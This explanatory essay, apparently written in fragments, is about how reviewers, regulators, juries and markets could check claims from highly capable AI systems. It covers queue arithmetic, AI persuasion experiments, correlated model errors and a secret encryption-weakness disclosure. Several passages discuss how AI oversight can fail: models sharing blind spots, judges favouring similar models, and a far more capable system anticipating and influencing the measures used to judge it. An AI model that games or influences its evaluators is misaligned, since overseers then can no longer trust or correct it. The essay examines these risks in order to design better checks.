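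Naming a person gives that person a reason to demand a better check and to delay when none is available, but it doesn't improve anyone's ability to judge a superhuman claim. Whoever has the power to stop also has to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had been concerned about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

These roles have long existed in medicine, aviation and banking, but Rosenbacke and colleagues are still only proposing them for AI developers. They found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. A laboratory could publish its decision records and review times without waiting for its competitors, but an outside supervisor would need a contract and eventually a law. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

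### The danger of an official judge of truth

Any institution whose verdicts shape what AI systems say will have political power. *Truthful AI* warns that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. Mistakes could also spread much further. Readers can now find other accounts when a fact-checker wrongly rates a statement as false, but if several developers train their models on that verdict, the mistake could appear in answers to millions of people.

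Allowing cautious statements on controversial questions would give dissenters some protection. But a commenter on the EA Forum objected that people disagree about which questions are controversial, so partisan evaluators could treat even a carefully worded minority view as bad faith. The commenter also worried about the record of existing institutions that check the truth of public statements.

In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *Truthful AI*, one contributor replied that people can question an AI system in ways they can't question an encyclopedia, such as by asking what might have biased its answer, what the best opposing argument is, or how it would bet. The contributor conceded that some people won't ask, and that the same political bias could affect the system's answers to these questions.

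Using several evaluators would avoid relying on a single official judge. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal for governments to license private organisations that verify what AI developers do. But if developers could choose their evaluator, they would have a reason to choose the most lenient, so someone else would have to assign it.

Limiting evaluators to claims with an agreed test, such as a measurement, a formal proof or the text of a cited document, would reduce the danger further. Political opponents can accept the result of such a test even when they distrust the institution that ran it. Claims about the causes of a recession or the effects of a new law would then have no official verdict, and developers would have to train their models on those subjects without one.

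## Volume, persuasion and shared errors

Audits, deposits and release rules work only if the people who apply them can keep up with the claims and judge each one on the evidence. Both become harder when a developer can produce thousands of papers at once, its models argue better than human experts, and the people checking the papers use the same models in their own work.

### When claims arrive faster than reviewers can read them

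A review process slows down sharply before it reaches its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, papers arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in turn, spending a varying amount of time on each. If the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average queue, including the paper under review, is:

papers in the queue = *u*/(1 − *u*)

The average is 4 papers when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Once papers arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, the queue never settles. If *λ* papers arrive each year and reviewers finish *μ*, then:

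backlog after *t* years = (*λ* − *μ*)*t*

Submissions to the AAAI conference doubled in a year to more than 30,000 for 2026. Suppose a journal with enough referees for 15,000 papers a year saw its submissions double from 15,000 to 30,000. After one year, 15,000 papers would be waiting, and a new submission would wait another year for review. If submissions doubled again while the journal found 20% more referees, the backlog would reach 57,000 papers by the end of the second year, a wait of more than three years.

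A conference has to settle its programme by a fixed date, so if it receives too many papers, it has to review only some of them in full or spend less time on each. At AAAI, about a quarter of the submissions never reached full review.

Suppose submissions double, the referees' total hours stay the same, and each hour of reading has the same chance of exposing any remaining error. A check that used to catch 30% of errors then catches 16% if every paper gets half the time (1 − √0.7), and 15% if half the papers get the full time and the rest pass unread. For a check that used to catch 90%, the figures are 68% and 45%. Organisers with a good check should therefore spread their hours across all the papers, but with a check as weak as refereeing the choice makes almost no difference. The calculation ignores the time a referee needs to understand a paper, which counts against very short reviews.

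*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that institutions used to treat competent-looking work as a sign of competence. AI is making plausible work easier to produce faster than it is making verification easier, so a journal can keep publishing as usual while acceptance becomes a weaker sign of competence. Lovén gives no figures for this, but AAAI's growth and the many AI-written position papers at NeurIPS are consistent with the argument.

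An institution can also automate its reviews. AAAI's AI reviews cost less than a dollar each, so 60,000 would cost less than $60,000 and clear the imaginary journal's backlog in a few days. Lovén thinks the limit would then be how much delegated judgment a community will accept before it stops treating the results as authoritative. An institution could measure this by offering a human-only track and counting how many people choose it.

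### AI systems against expert persuaders

People still have to decide what to do with an AI system's report, and AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

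| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement over the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

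The AI system wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. In another of the team's experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

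These experiments measured the effect of single conversations. They don't show how well an AI system could persuade people covertly, for example by slanting its answers over several weeks whenever a certain policy came up. But referees, judges and jurors spend much of their time on open arguments.

### From political opinions to questions of fact

The experiments do not show that an AI system could persuade a panel of toxicologists to approve a dangerous drug. They measured opinions about policy, which have no agreed right answers, so someone whose agreement rises from 40 to 53 has not necessarily made a mistake and may have learned something true. The participants were also members of the public who heard one side for a quarter of an hour, whereas a referee has weeks and can look up the sources, and a jury hears both sides.

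Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The lead was 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th. Knowledge may give experts some protection, but these participants were not experts, and the figures measure AI's lead over humans rather than how far AI changed participants' views.

The AI system's advantage in volume is likely to matter for questions of fact too. Over six replies, it would write about 1,760 words and a debater about 320. A referee who checks each claim separately would soon fall behind and have to accept some on trust. An institution can reduce this advantage with word limits, as courts do for written arguments and Kenton and colleagues did for their AI critic. The AI system would still be persuasive under a limit, since the restricted version shifted people's views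 about as much as the coached champions did.

Warnings can also help protect people against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 people in total, that tested a short warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and to give one-sided information. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which people saw the chatbot's aim and exact instructions before the conversation. This reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 policy questions tested. The researchers had chosen questions on which AI was especially persuasive.

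A warning helps a factual check only if it makes people more sceptical of false claims than of true ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and a warning raises a checker's detection rate from 30% to 50% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 25%. The checker catches 20 more false claims and wrongly rejects 180 more true ones. The share of false claims among those that pass falls only from 7.6% to 6.9%. Opposing experts had a similar effect on Levett and Kovera's mock jurors, who became more sceptical of sound and flawed studies alike.

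### Checks that miss the same errors

Institutions can make up for a weak check by adding others. If two independent checks each catch 30% of false claims, together they catch 51% (1 − 0.7²), and four catch 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). But if all four miss the same claims, the total stays at 30%.

Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If four independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of true claims, and a single objection is enough to reject a claim, together they reject about 19% of true claims. But if 10% of all claims are false, only 3.2% of those that pass all four checks are false, compared with 7.6% of those that pass a single check.

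Most real checks overlap partly. For two checks with the same detection rate *d*, whose successes and failures have a correlation of *ρ*:

share caught by at least one = 1 − (1 − *d*)² − *ρd*(1 − *d*)

If each check catches 30% of false claims (*d* = 30%) and the checks' errors have a correlation of 0.62, two checks together catch 38%. The second check adds 8 percentage points, instead of the 21 it would add if the errors were uncorrelated. The 0.62 figure comes from six language models' errors on Polymarket questions. Errors in forecasting may overlap more or less than errors in reviewing, so this is only an illustration.

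In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured the overlap more directly by comparing more than 350 models on benchmark questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), and also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

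Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, and getting a benchmark question wrong is different from missing a flaw in a paper. Still, the results suggest that a second company's model may not provide an independent check. A developer or journal can test this by planting errors in papers and counting how many both models miss.

People in different institutions increasingly use similar AI tools. In the Frontiers survey, 53% of peer reviewers used AI. The American Bar Association found that 30% of the lawyers it surveyed used it in 2024, and a Reuters Institute survey begun the same year found that 56% of British journalists used it at work at least once a week. These figures are probably too low by now, and they include harmless uses such as transcribing an interview. But suppose a referee, a lawyer, a reporter and a trader each catch 30% of false claims, and that half the time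 all four rely on the same AI system's assessment. Together they would catch about 53% of false claims, compared with 76% if they always judged independently.

Shared blind spots can also hide how many errors remain. Suppose two reviewers each find 30 errors in a set of papers, and 9 errors are on both lists. If the reviewers worked independently, the second found 30% of the errors that the first had found, so the 30 errors on the second list are probably about 30% of the total. This suggests about 100 errors altogether:

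estimated total = (found by first × found by second)/found by both

If the reviewers use similar tools, they might find 25 of the same errors. The formula then gives an estimate of 36 errors in total, although there could still be 100. Their lists together contain 35, so an editor would conclude that one error was left when there could be 65.

### Whether the checks fail together

A large gap in ability could make even institutions with separate staff and tools fail on the same claims. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) makes this argument about AI systems with political authority. Rost thinks that theories of government have always assumed a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and the people they rule, and that several safeguards depend on this similarity.

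Rost gives a central bank as an example of a smaller gap. Legislators can read the bank's minutes, question its officials and influence who runs it. If the minutes reveal little, the other two safeguards still work, because the legislators and their economists can see whether inflation is on target. An AI system far more capable than its overseers would weaken all three at once, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves.

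Institutions that check factual claims also depend on a shared source of expertise. When a claim concerns chemistry, a journal sends it to a chemist, a judge hears testimony from one, and a reporter calls one. A replication market pays out according to what chemists find. If no chemist can evaluate the claim, all of these institutions will struggle to check it, and adding another institution that consults chemists won't help.

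Rost calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to keep the existing safeguards working, so part of Rost's conclusion, that these safeguards then fail, follows from the definitions. The argument doesn't establish which claims will fall beyond that point. Rost considers only a single AI system and accepts that several systems with different goals might check one another, although similar models could make the same mistakes.

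Checking a claim is often much easier than producing it. It can be extremely hard to find the prime factors of a 600-digit number, but anyone with a computer can multiply them together in an instant. Lean's kernel checks a proof without anyone having to understand why it works, and an experiment can refute a prediction whatever reasoning led to it. These checks don't become weaker when the author is cleverer, as long as the author can't tamper with them. But many important claims have no such test. No single demonstration can show that nobody will ever break into a computer system, for example, although one break-in is enough to show that the system is insecure.

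Another reply is that AI strengthens the checkers too. AI searches have exposed false theorems in mathematics preprints, and AI traders can research claims too obscure for people to bother with. How much this helps may depend on whether the checkers' models are as good as the one that produced the claim. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, a critic helped only in the pairings where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. OpenAI's October manuscripts came from a model that the company had not released, so outsiders had to check them with weaker models.

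People can also trust a system because of its record, without following its reasoning. Rost accepts this when the system is moderately more capable than people, but points out that a far more capable one could anticipate and influence the measures by which people judge it. This argument is strong where a check ends in somebody's judgment, as it does for an AI system that runs an economy. It is much weaker where the check ends in a test that the system can't influence, such as when it predicts the results of chemical tests and independent laboratories choose the chemicals and carry out the tests.

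### An encryption warning with the methods withheld

In December 2026, government agencies, reporters and markets had to respond to a claim whose evidence was secret. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that should also withstand quantum computers. The NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use (advisory quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

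In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

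The statement doesn't specify whether both companies found the same weakness, so their separate discoveries may not be a replication. Other researchers couldn't check, because they had no paper to examine. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers soon judged that attack impractical, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending*. Because Anthropic had published the method, people outside the company and the government could assess how much the attack mattered.

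Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provided the clearest confirmation of the secret result. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. This is strong evidence, since the NCSC employs specialists and would damage its reputation by endorsing a mistake. But it had learned of the discovery from its American partner, the NSA, through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how anyone had established that it was valid. The two agencies provided separate checks only if the NCSC's experts worked through the mathematics themselves instead of relying on the NSA's assessment.

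Reporters then narrowed down what the discovery might affect. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter who said the findings had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The newspaper could not test this, and readers can't tell whether the two sources had seen the mathematics or heard about it from the same person. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. His advice is consistent with the newspaper's report, because a precaution can reasonably cover more than the known weakness.

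Bitcoin authorises payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so its owners had a reason to worry. The price fell almost 14% on 3 December, then recovered to a loss of just over 8%, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). By the next morning it was at $50,330, down 15% in 48 hours. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026) adds that several smaller cryptocurrencies that advertise protection against quantum computers rose 10% to 40%. Traders were therefore reacting to the encryption warning, not just selling cryptocurrencies in general.

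Bitcoin's 14% fall mostly reflected how people felt about a warning they couldn't check, since there was no public evidence that the findings applied to Bitcoin's signatures. The fall was therefore a poor measure of what traders believed about the discovery. If a break would make Bitcoin worthless and nothing else affected the price, the fall would mean that traders had raised their estimate of the chance of a break by about 14 percentage points, but if a break would only halve the price, it would mean about 28 points. Some traders probably sold only because they expected others to sell.

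Organisations' decisions about their own systems are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI had been several years away from switching to the new standards, but brought the switch forward to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027. These expensive steps suggest that people who knew more than the public took the weaknesses seriously. The NCSC, however, kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

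Cryptographers come to trust an encryption algorithm after many people have tried to break it in public and failed. The companies said that the weaknesses the AI systems found had always existed, so all those people had missed them. Experts who learn the same techniques can have the same blind spots. Similar models may also make the same mistakes, but they can still be a useful addition to a human check.

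The companies had good reasons to keep the method secret, since publishing it could help attackers before anyone had replaced the old encryption. But they could have let outsiders check a forged signature or a hash of their results, and their statement of 5 December included neither. If the attack was practical, independent cryptographers could have supplied a new public key and asked the companies to forge a signature that matched it. Anyone could have verified the forgery without learning the method, although the test would have revealed which algorithm was weak. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. If the companies had published one, anyone could recompute it once the document was released and confirm that the companies had written the document by December 2026, though not that it was correct.
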